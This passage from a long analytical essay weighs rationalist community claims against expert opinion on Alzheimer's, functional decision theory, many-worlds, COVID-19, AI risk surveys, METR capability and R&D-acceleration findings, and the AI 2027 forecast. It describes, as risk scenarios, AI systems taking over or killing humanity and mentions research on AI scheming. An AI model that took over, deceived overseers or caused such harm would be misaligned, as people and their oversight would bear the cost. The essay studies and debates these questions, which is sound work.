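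The most informative trials treat people before they have symptoms. One such trial, of an Eli Lilly anti-amyloid drug, was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). Until such trials have results, it is reasonable to doubt the amyloid hypothesis, as some specialists do. Fraud is another reason for doubt. Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026) notes that journals have retracted several studies that claimed amyloid drives the disease. When earlier fraud came to light, Schneider-Joseph replied that it affected very few of the hundreds of papers in his notes.

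Wentworth's claim that the field had only correlations was wrong whichever way the trials turn out. The genetic evidence dates from the early 1990s, and introductory reviews discuss it. This is a clear example of a rationalist dismissing a field without knowing its main argument, but another member of the community pointed this out, and the community's most popular blog published his case in full. The critic's complaint is limited evidence about rationalists in general because it rests on a handful of debates that he judged himself.

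### LessWrong's answers to philosophical questions

Lewis made a broader complaint about philosophy. He said specialists who look at rationalists' views on a question are usually very unimpressed, even if they agree with the conclusion, and gave free will, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics as examples. He is an atheist, but found LessWrong's case against God "woefully rudimentary" compared with the academic debate.

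Lewis's evidence was mostly his own impression of what specialists thought. One participant asked for better evidence and said the claim didn't match their experience of talking to physicists. Lewis also admitted that he didn't know several of these subjects well, so he couldn't show where the rationalists' arguments failed.

Yudkowsky's defender replied that LessWrong was trying to find the truth and did not need to write the most sophisticated refutation of every opponent, just as someone can be right about God without having read much theology. The defender added that a few useful ideas, such as treating the mind as a kind of computation and belief as a matter of probability, could put people ahead on several philosophical questions at once, and that most philosophers had not combined these ideas because they came from different fields and spread slowly. The philosopher Gary Drescher had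 reached many of the same conclusions as Yudkowsky largely on his own.

Lewis answered that the approach wasn't new. The logical positivists, who wanted to replace much of philosophy with logic and science, tried something similar about a century ago. They were influential until other philosophers found serious problems in their work. W. V. Quine, one of the most famous philosophers of the twentieth century, had a similar outlook, and philosophers know his work well, so it is hard to argue that philosophers reject LessWrong's approach because they are unfamiliar with it. Lewis suspected that the approach appeals most to people who don't know the subject.

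The defender thought these comparisons were too loose, because neither the positivists nor Quine worked with modern ideas about probability and software. Neither side could settle the matter, since philosophers may disagree about free will indefinitely. If a field never reaches an answer, its low opinion of an outsider could mean that either the outsider or the field is wrong. Decision theory is a better test, because rationalists proposed their own theory and submitted it to specialists.

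### Functional decision theory

Decision theorists study what it is rational to choose, and many of their arguments concern a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. You face an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take either the closed box alone or both. Someone who is very good at predicting people has already put $1 million in the closed box if they predicted you would take only that one, and left it empty if they predicted you would take both.

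If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 (99% of $1 million), and people who take both average $11,000 (1% of $1 million, plus $1,000). But the $1 million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, therefore recommends taking both.

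Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, proposed an alternative in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They compare the situation to two identical calculators. If one shows 12 for a sum, the other must too, although neither causes the other's answer. A good predictor has to work out what your way of making decisions will produce, so the prediction and your choice are results of the same calculation. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. They say you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it appears, including in the predictor's reasoning, and should therefore take only the closed box.

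A simpler theory, evidential decision theory, also recommends taking one box, because doing so is good evidence that you are about to be rich. But it handles mere correlations badly. Suppose smoking were harmless, and smokers got cancer more often only because one gene caused both the cancer and the wish to smoke. Avoiding cigarettes wouldn't change your genes, but evidential decision theory still seems to recommend it. Functional decision theory doesn't, because the gene is not a copy of your decision procedure.

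One difficulty is that the theory requires people to reason about impossibilities. A decision procedure is like a mathematical function, with only one possible output for a given situation. To compare options, a person has to imagine the procedure producing an output it doesn't produce, which is like asking what else would be true if 7 + 5 were 13. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this requirement, and there is no generally accepted way to meet it.

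Academic decision theorists have mostly not taken up the theory. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many rationalists take it very seriously while academics in the field do not. He thought it had serious problems, though he described his criticism as a sign of respect. Lewis had heard of specialists who came across the work through MIRI's workshops or online, and reported that their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing.

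The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal. He writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended accepting a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz published his criticisms to explain why academics find the theory hard to accept and why he thinks it is wrong.

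In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and also followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under the theory he should have children. Schwarz finds this absurd, because the man already exists whatever he does.

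Supporters accept such results. They judge a theory by how well the people who follow it do overall, and point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person makes the best of the situation they are in. The two sides disagree about what a theory of rational choice is for, which no experiment can settle.

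This dispute doesn't show contempt for specialists, since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote and revised an academic paper and submitted it for peer review. One commenter thought it exceptional that anyone without formal training in philosophy had come close to publication, given that the best journals reject more than 95% of submissions. Rejection by a journal is also weak evidence that a theory is false. But if most specialists who have looked at the theory remain unconvinced, where rationalists first heard of it probably explains much of its popularity among them.

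### Many-worlds

Yudkowsky favours the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which physicists disagree about. Lewis listed it among the subjects where specialists were unimpressed by rationalists. The dispute is about the wave function, which describes a particle as a combination of several possible outcomes. Physicists see only one outcome when they measure the particle. On the many-worlds view, the others happen too, in branches we can't observe.

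Shulman defends Yudkowsky on this question by first sorting the interpretations of quantum mechanics into three groups. Many-worlds and similar views treat the whole wave function as real. Others add new physics that picks out one part of it as our world. The rest, in his view, amount to refusing to discuss whether the unseen parts are real, so their supporters don't contradict Yudkowsky.

Shulman then looked at how similar arguments had turned out in the past. Scientists have repeatedly discovered that the world is larger than people thought and that humans have no special place in it, as when they found other stars like the Sun with planets. That favours theories which don't treat our branch as special. He added that experiments had failed to find the new physics some rival interpretations need, and he thought views like many-worlds had gained support, particularly among physicists who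 study the foundations of the subject.

Shulman engages with the literature, explaining why physicists disagree without calling any of them stupid. But the arguments support favouring many-worlds more than being almost certain of it. Physicists who know all these arguments still reject the conclusion, and the main interpretations that add no new physics make the same predictions.

### COVID-19

Rationalists often cite the pandemic as their best judgment outside AI, and Brennan credits them with being right about it early. In late February 2020 the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich published "Seeing the Smoke", which described a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Most people who were alone reported it, but most of those sitting with strangers who ignored it did nothing. Falkovich thought people were reacting to the coronavirus in the same way, and urged readers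 to prepare without waiting for others to look worried. On 28 February LessWrong users started a thread of practical advice in which people had to justify each suggestion.

Rationalists were ahead of many politicians and journalists, but epidemiologists had warned about the virus earlier. On 31 January Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung of the University of Hong Kong warned in *The Lancet* that self-sustaining outbreaks in major cities around the world could become inevitable. In February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch predicted that 40% to 70% of people would catch the virus within a year. US health agencies weren't uniformly complacent. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told Americans that the question was now when the virus would spread in their country, not whether it would.

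So Falkovich's post was a sensible reaction to what specialists already thought. Rationalists disagreed more sharply with officials about masks. At the end of February, the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks and said they didn't protect ordinary people. Scott Alexander reviewed the research in March and thought masks probably helped somewhat. Again, some specialists agreed, including George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, who told the journal *Science* that month that people in Western countries were making a big mistake by not wearing them.

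In an April 2020 essay, "A Failure, But Not of Prediction", Alexander admitted that he had failed over the pandemic too. He noted that on 20 February a group of forecasters with excellent records had given only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases within a month, which is what happened. He thought people's main mistake was treating the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, rather than failing to foresee the spread, because even a 10% chance of disaster justified preparing.

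Rationalists who stocked up in February applied that reasoning well, and they didn't need to know more than epidemiologists to do it. But a few good posts can't show how many members were worried at the time, and Alexander's admission suggests that some of the best-informed members were not worried enough.

### Counting the cases

| Dispute | Rationalist claim | Specialists' views | Use of the literature | Outcome by late 2026 |
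| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of Japan | Tight money cost Japan trillions | Divided; some economists agreed that money was too tight | Yudkowsky relied on blogs and got the growth trend wrong | The policy may have helped, but the size of the benefit is unproven |
| Alzheimer's disease | Evidence for amyloid is only correlational | Most accept a causal role; some, like Herrup, don't | Wentworth's was shallow, Schneider-Joseph's extensive | The claim was wrong; the cause is still disputed |
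| Functional decision theory | It improves on the academic theories | Mostly unconvinced | Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for specialists and submitted to a journal | Rejected by a journal; no decisive test |
| Many-worlds | It is clearly the best interpretation | Divided | Good, according to Shulman | Unresolved |
| COVID-19 | Prepare for a pandemic now | Several epidemiologists had already warned of one | Varied | Correct, but later than the specialists |

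This table can't be used to estimate how often rationalists are right, because people remember the cases that suit their argument. Suppose rationalists had disagreed with specialists 200 times and been right 60 times, or 30%. If their admirers accurately retell 40% of the successes and 5% of the failures, the public will hear of 24 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 77%. If critics accurately retell 5% of the successes and 40% of the failures, the public will hear of 3 successes and 56 failures, a success rate of 5%.

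A doubtful example tells us much more about someone's record when he჻chose it as his strongest than when a critic picked it. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky presumably searched his memory for times he had known better than experts, and put the Bank of Japan example first because it stood out. If that example is doubtful, the ones he left out are probably no better.

The five cases are also more alike than a representative sample would be. Three centre on Yudkowsky, who is unusually willing to contradict a profession. All five are disputes, and a rationalist who reads the experts and agrees with them has little reason to write a post about it, so the cases don't show how often members defer to experts.

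A researcher could avoid most of these problems by randomly sampling old LessWrong posts about medicine or economics and picking out every claim that contradicted specialists at the time. Specialists could then judge these claims alongside similar ones by academics writing outside their own fields, without knowing who wrote any of them. If the LessWrong claims were actually right about 30% of the time, the researcher would need roughly 80 settled disputes to measure that rate to within ten percentage points.

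## AI risk as the main test of the community's independence from experts

Defenders' best example of rationalists knowing better than experts is AI. In the 2000s, rationalists were saying that machines might outthink people and then kill them, while most AI researchers ignored the idea or found it embarrassing. Even Lewis, who credits the community with little else, counts this as a big success. But "taking AI seriously" combines several claims, and rationalists could be right about some and wrong about others. The claims are that AI would become very capable, that this would happen by a certain date and through a certain technical route, and that it would be dangerous.

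### The early warnings and the experts' reactions

Worry about AI predates the rationalist community. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky took up this idea in the 1990s and at first welcomed it. In 2000 he helped found an institute to build superhuman AI, and a few years later he decided that such an AI would be dangerous by default. By his 2008 debate with Hanson, he was warning that AI might take over the world.

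Senior AI researchers mostly disagreed. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another prominent researcher, asked the AAAI's fellows when superintelligence would arrive. None of the 80 who answered expected it within ten years, about two-thirds thought it was more than 25 years away, and a quarter said it would never come.

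These experts gave opinions more often than arguments, which fits what Karnofsky heard from his friends in machine learning. As late as 2020, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris wrote in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that very few sceptical experts had gone through the arguments point by point. Rationalists were therefore overruling experts' impressions, which is easier than overruling worked-out positions.

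The lack of expert criticism also left weaknesses in the rationalists' arguments. Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found several. According to one popular argument, most of the goals an AI could have would lead it to do harm, so the AI that people build probably will too. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has ten windows, this is true of 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, but engineers reliably choose the one with every window closed. The result depends on how people select a design, which the argument did little to address.

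### How AI researchers' opinions moved

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation close to the rationalist community. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The estimated year had been 2060 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016.

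The surveyed researchers' estimates of the danger barely changed. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median chance they gave to an outcome as bad as human extinction has been at least 5% in every survey since 2016. The typical conference author already gave it 5% in the year of Etzioni's poll, which complicates the story that experts dismissed the risk until events proved them wrong. Perhaps ordinary researchers were less dismissive than famous ones, or perhaps many had never considered the question until they were surveyed.

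The newest large survey of AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. When 4,260 researchers were asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Most (87%) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, although 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The survey came out in March 2026, but researchers answered it in the summer of 2024, before much of the recent progress.

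These surveys are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity and still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. But neither result supports Yudkowsky's view that disaster is nearly certain. Researchers' views on how soon AI will be very capable have moved closer to those of rationalists, but most researchers still think AI is far less dangerous than the community's most pessimistic members do.

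O'Donovan's team, social scientists at University College London, also objected to the AI Impacts surveys. They argued that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

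If many sceptics refused as Dietterich did, the 5% median would be too high. AI Impacts replied that its invitation doesn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or about 1,700 of the 20,000 people invited, had stayed away because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers. That percentile was still 5% on at least one of the two kinds of extinction question.

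The two teams disagree about the UCL survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. The UCL team sent 99,516 invitations, and 7,595 people started the survey (7.6%), but the team used answers from only 4,260 of them (4.3%). The lower figure is the fairer comparison, though most people invited to either survey did not respond.

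### How capable AI has become

Rationalists were right that AI would become very capable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human if a model can complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on largely software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

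This pace has surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the figure would be around 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said her forecasts already felt much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure is fairly close to her original prediction, so she may have conceded too early, though the tasks had changed in between.

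Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of fast AI timelines, was not surprised. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of a software engineering measure as evidence that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general.

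Experts who thought AI would remain narrow and weak were wrong, but the stronger claim that it will outdo people at everything is still a prediction. The AAAI fellows who said in 2016 that superintelligence was more than 25 years away can't be proved right until 2041, though they would be proved wrong if it arrived sooner.

### Garfinkel's audit of Yudkowsky's forecasts

Rationalists did much worse on dates and technical details, at least if Yudkowsky is the example. In April 2022 he published an essay saying that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to do so with dignity. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate out of respect for its author. He listed several past forecasts that he thought were dramatic and overconfident:

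- **Nanotechnology.** In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought they would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- **Building AI himself.** In 2001 he expected his small team to create an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also began designing a programming language, Flare, for the purpose.
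- **A sudden breakthrough.** In 2008 he imagined a few programmers with some deep insights and little computing power creating "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then rewrite its own code and set off an intelligence explosion.
- **The strength of the argument.** Around the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at roughly 50%, although Garfinkel thought the published case still had important gaps.

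The first two predictions were wrong. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made them and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel objected that this disavowal addressed a different mistake, Yudkowsky's failure to see how hard it would be to make AI safe. Garfinkel hadn't seen Yudkowsky acknowledge that he also had a habit of expecting dramatic technology too soon.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full list would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, still thought the method was unfair, because a search for big failures will always favour cautious people, who make no big claims, over original ones. Ngo wrote that for someone breaking new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident but was one of the world's best thinkers on the subject, and that most effective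 altruists should take his ideas more seriously.

Garfinkel replied that being original and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. He later pointed out that the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, because they may have been early partly out of overconfidence.

The exact probability that AI will kill everyone matters a great deal to anyone deciding where to spend money. One commenter gave the example of preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, that work matters in only one future out of 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half. Ngo thought few real decisions depended on the exact probability in this way, and that funders should adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then learn from his general picture of the problem.

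Garfinkel then published a list of things he would have done differently. He said he hadn't properly defended his main claim, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other people who have thought hard about AI risk. He also said he should have explained that he used the examples that came to mind first. He might have dropped one about an argument that powerful AI systems will behave as if they were maximising something, because other researchers had shown him a more charitable reading. But he still thought Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. When some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, he replied that few people of Yudkowsky's age at the time start an organisation because they expect a technology to kill everyone within about a decade.

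These admissions make the audit more credible on the points that Garfinkel kept. We still can't infer from it how often Yudkowsky is right, and it doesn't cover other rationalists, many of whom never shared his timelines.

### The technical route

The "brain in a box" scenario does not match how AI has developed. AI companies built today's systems with huge amounts of data and computing power, and several companies reached similar abilities at about the same time. This history better fits Hanson's argument that Yudkowsky underrated data and computing power. However, Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel considers a dead end.

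Yudkowsky's central idea, that AI would speed up its own development, looks more plausible now than it did when Garfinkel wrote. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

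That doesn't mean progress will run away as Yudkowsky expected. *Updates from METR report*, a LessWrong post by Davidson (2026), divided the process into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. An intelligence explosion needs all three to stay strong even without extra computing power. Davidson thought the first step was much stronger than he had realised. On the second, he thought a doubling of speed was enough to refute the economists who expected bottlenecks almost immediately. But researchers also need computers to run experiments, and a shortage could still slow progress later. He now thought it much more likely that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but considered an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

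Yudkowsky was wrong about who would build advanced AI and how much computing power they would need. He may have been right about the feedback loop, but its eventual strength is still unknown.

### How dangerous it will be

The least settled question is how dangerous advanced AI will be, and estimates depend heavily on who gives them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the two groups should have talked to each other and converged, but they didn't. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

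The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's newest figures, from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. *Survey of AI safety leaders*, also recent, covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk.

| Group | Event | Median estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
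| Specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The estimates in the table are for different events, so only large gaps between them mean much. Selection probably has the biggest effect. titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who often criticises effective altruists' claims about AI, pointed out that AI ethicists are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Audiences at public talks also select themselves. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people arriving at a Harvard talk on AI existential risk gave a median estimate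 of about 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, which makes it possible to check the forecasters. Both groups underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, but superforecasters did so by more:

| AI result | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
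| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four questions depend on how fast AI improves in general, so someone who misjudged that would get every one of them wrong. Multiplying the ratios would make the results about 65 times as likely on the specialists' view as on the superforecasters', but that treats the questions as independent, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and specialists were even more over-optimistic than superforecasters about green hydrogen and capturing carbon from the air.

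People with views typical of the AI safety community have recently forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something like extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they also underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the community simply exaggerates AI's abilities.

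But being right about AI's progress doesn't make someone right about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of existential risk. Later evidence could separate the most extreme views, but only if people survive to see it. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 99% chance of killing everyone and another thinks the chance is 5%. If somebody builds it and people survive, that outcome is 95 times as likely on the second view.

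Smaller disasters can provide evidence sooner. Experts on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, even though they have been sceptical about extinction.

### The AI 2027 exchange

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and Scott Alexander helped write it. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The forecast relied partly on a mathematical model of time horizons, which titotal critiqued at length in June 2025.

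One of titotal's main objections was to a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

So if the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose that automating programming requires a horizon of 2,000 hours. The model reaches that horizon in about 27 months if it starts from one hour, and in about 36 months if it starts from one second. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the result by only nine months, whereas with steady doublings it would add nearly four years. The model's conclusion depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and much less on measurements of existing AI.

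The forecasters accepted some of titotal's criticisms and disputed others. In December 2025 they replied and released a rebuilt model, which predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. They attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, so titotal's objections don't explain most of it. Still, a pseudonymous critic found real faults in a famous forecast, and the forecasters responded in detail and in public.

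Then METR reported that AI was already roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz described as several months ahead of the original scenario. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). If so, the model's date may turn out to be nearly correct even though titotal was right about the model's flaws. Readers in 2025 still had less reason to believe that date than the equations suggested.

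The title *AI 2027* also implied more certainty than its authors had. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195.

### Who the outside experts are now

In 2008 it was easy to tell AI experts from rationalists. Since then the community's members and ideas have spread through the industry. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and many of Anthropic's early staff came from circles close to effective altruism. METR grew out of an organisation that Christiano founded. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the *AI 2027* timeline model, also contributed to METR's November report on capabilities.

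This makes it harder to use expert agreement as independent support for rationalists' views. A safety researcher at a leading laboratory who says that AI might kill everyone may know a great deal about AI, but may also have been influenced by reading Yudkowsky as a teenager. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, are better evidence because they had spent decades in the field before they began warning of extinction in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, still rejects the idea.

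Insiders sometimes surprise each other. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their forecasts were too far off for them to have been merely repeating a shared belief.

Outsiders now can't see much of the best evidence because companies keep it private. Anthropic let METR study its research but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A university researcher who doubts METR's conclusion can't check it. Rationalists once complained that experts dismissed them without giving reasons, but people close to the community now sometimes ask outsiders to accept conclusions without seeing all the evidence, though in this case it was Anthropic that withheld the evidence.

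Critics do get answers when they raise technical points. Besides the reply to titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report after readers noticed that it had misdescribed a forecast. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, but reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records the change in wording and that titotal helped prompt it. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team also wrote an essay on where the two sides agree with Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology.

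Cognitive scientists have had some influence from inside safety institutions, for example through the comparison of research on scheming to the old ape-language studies. AI ethicists and social scientists seem to get less of a hearing when they object to the choice of questions, although the co-authorship study found that ethics researchers are nearly as insular as safety researchers. AI Impacts replied at length to O'Donovan's team about sampling and response rates, and defended forecasting on the grounds that every policy depends on a guess about the future. That is a good reason to ask researchers for their guesses, but not to give extinction more attention than the harms that most of them put first. The UCL team called the reply "interesting" in a footnote and kept its criticism.

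## How rationalists compare with other communities

Critics and defenders of rationalists can draw different conclusions from the same facts by choosing different comparison groups. For example, men make up almost twice as large a share of LessWrong's users as of the American public, but about the same share as on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

Rationalists can reasonably be compared with the public or with similar people who never joined. The first comparison shows how much of ordinary life they have little contact with, which matters if they want a say in decisions that affect everyone. The second shows whether the community itself makes its members alike, and an accusation against rationalists in particular, rather than programmers in general, depends mostly on that.

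### Weyl's case for Silicon Valley

When Weyl gave up his campaign, he argued that people should compare the rationalists with Silicon Valley, not with a representative sample of the world. He thought their interest in economics, engineering and analytic philosophy mostly reflected habits of thought already common in the Valley. He explained their demographic similarity in the same way, though his impression, for which he gave no figures, was that they were even less diverse than the technology industry.

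That impression is probably right about the tech industry as a whole, but not about programmers. Google and Microsoft have reported in recent years that around a third of their employees are women, but that figure includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. Surveys of developers find far fewer women, with 5% in JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2023* (2023) and 5.6% in State of JS's *Demographics* (2025), which covered more than 10,000 users of JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since *A look at gender demographics in the developer community* reports that the JavaScript survey has struggled to attract women from the start.

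Occupation doesn't fully explain why LessWrong is so male, though. In its 2024 survey 57.7% of respondents were in computing. If 92.7% of them were men, as in the JavaScript survey, then about 90% of everyone else must have been men too for the total to reach 91.6%:

(0.916 − 0.577 × 0.927) / 0.423 ≈ 0.90

Outside computing, few large professions are that male. So something else about LessWrong probably attracts men or puts women off, unless women who use the site are less willing to answer a very long survey. The LessWrong figure is also based on sex at birth, so it counts transgender women as male, while respondents to the JavaScript survey reported how they describe themselves.

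Silicon Valley has two weaknesses as a baseline. Many rationalists have never lived or worked there, and Weyl himself called it extremely insular, so a community that resembles it could still be far too narrow to judge well. Comparing the two can show where the rationalists' narrowness came from, but not whether it does harm.

Weyl's essay describes other groups that compete with rationalists for loyalty in Silicon Valley, including a left-wing scene around the magazine *Logic* and a cluster around the investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Balaji Srinivasan. He compared the links between these groups and the rationalists to those among competitors in a niche sport. Nobody seems to have surveyed the rationalists and these groups about what they read and whose evidence they trust, which would be a better comparison because it would cover people with similar jobs in the same place.

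### Who uses other online communities

Surveys of online communities are easier to find. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of Wikipedia's editors were men and 14% women in the latest survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia. According to the foundation's *Community Insights* page, the survey ran in March and April 2024, the same year as LessWrong's.

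Stack Overflow's most recent figure is from 2022. *Stack Overflow Didn’t Ask How Bad Its Gender Problem Is This Year* (2023) reports that men were 92% of respondents that year, and that the company dropped the question the following year. Hacker News, a technology forum that is probably one of the communities most similar to LessWrong, doesn't appear to publish figures on its users.

Men are a smaller majority among Americans who regularly get news on Reddit, at 67% according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). Hobby forums vary more. The *Full Intfiction Demographic Survey*, which closed at the end of 2025, covered a forum for interactive fiction, or text-based games that players advance by making choices or typing commands. About 67% of its respondents were men and 18% were women.

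Fan fiction communities, where people write new stories about existing characters, are skewed just as far in the other direction, with very few men. *Six Demographic Takeaways from the 2025 Tolkien Fanfiction Survey* (Walls-Thumma, 2026) reports that only 5% of 436 people were men. *Fan Demographics on Archive of Our Own* (Rouse and Stanfill) reports a similar result from 5,000 responses in 2022 for Archive of Our Own, a site that hosts fan fiction of every kind.

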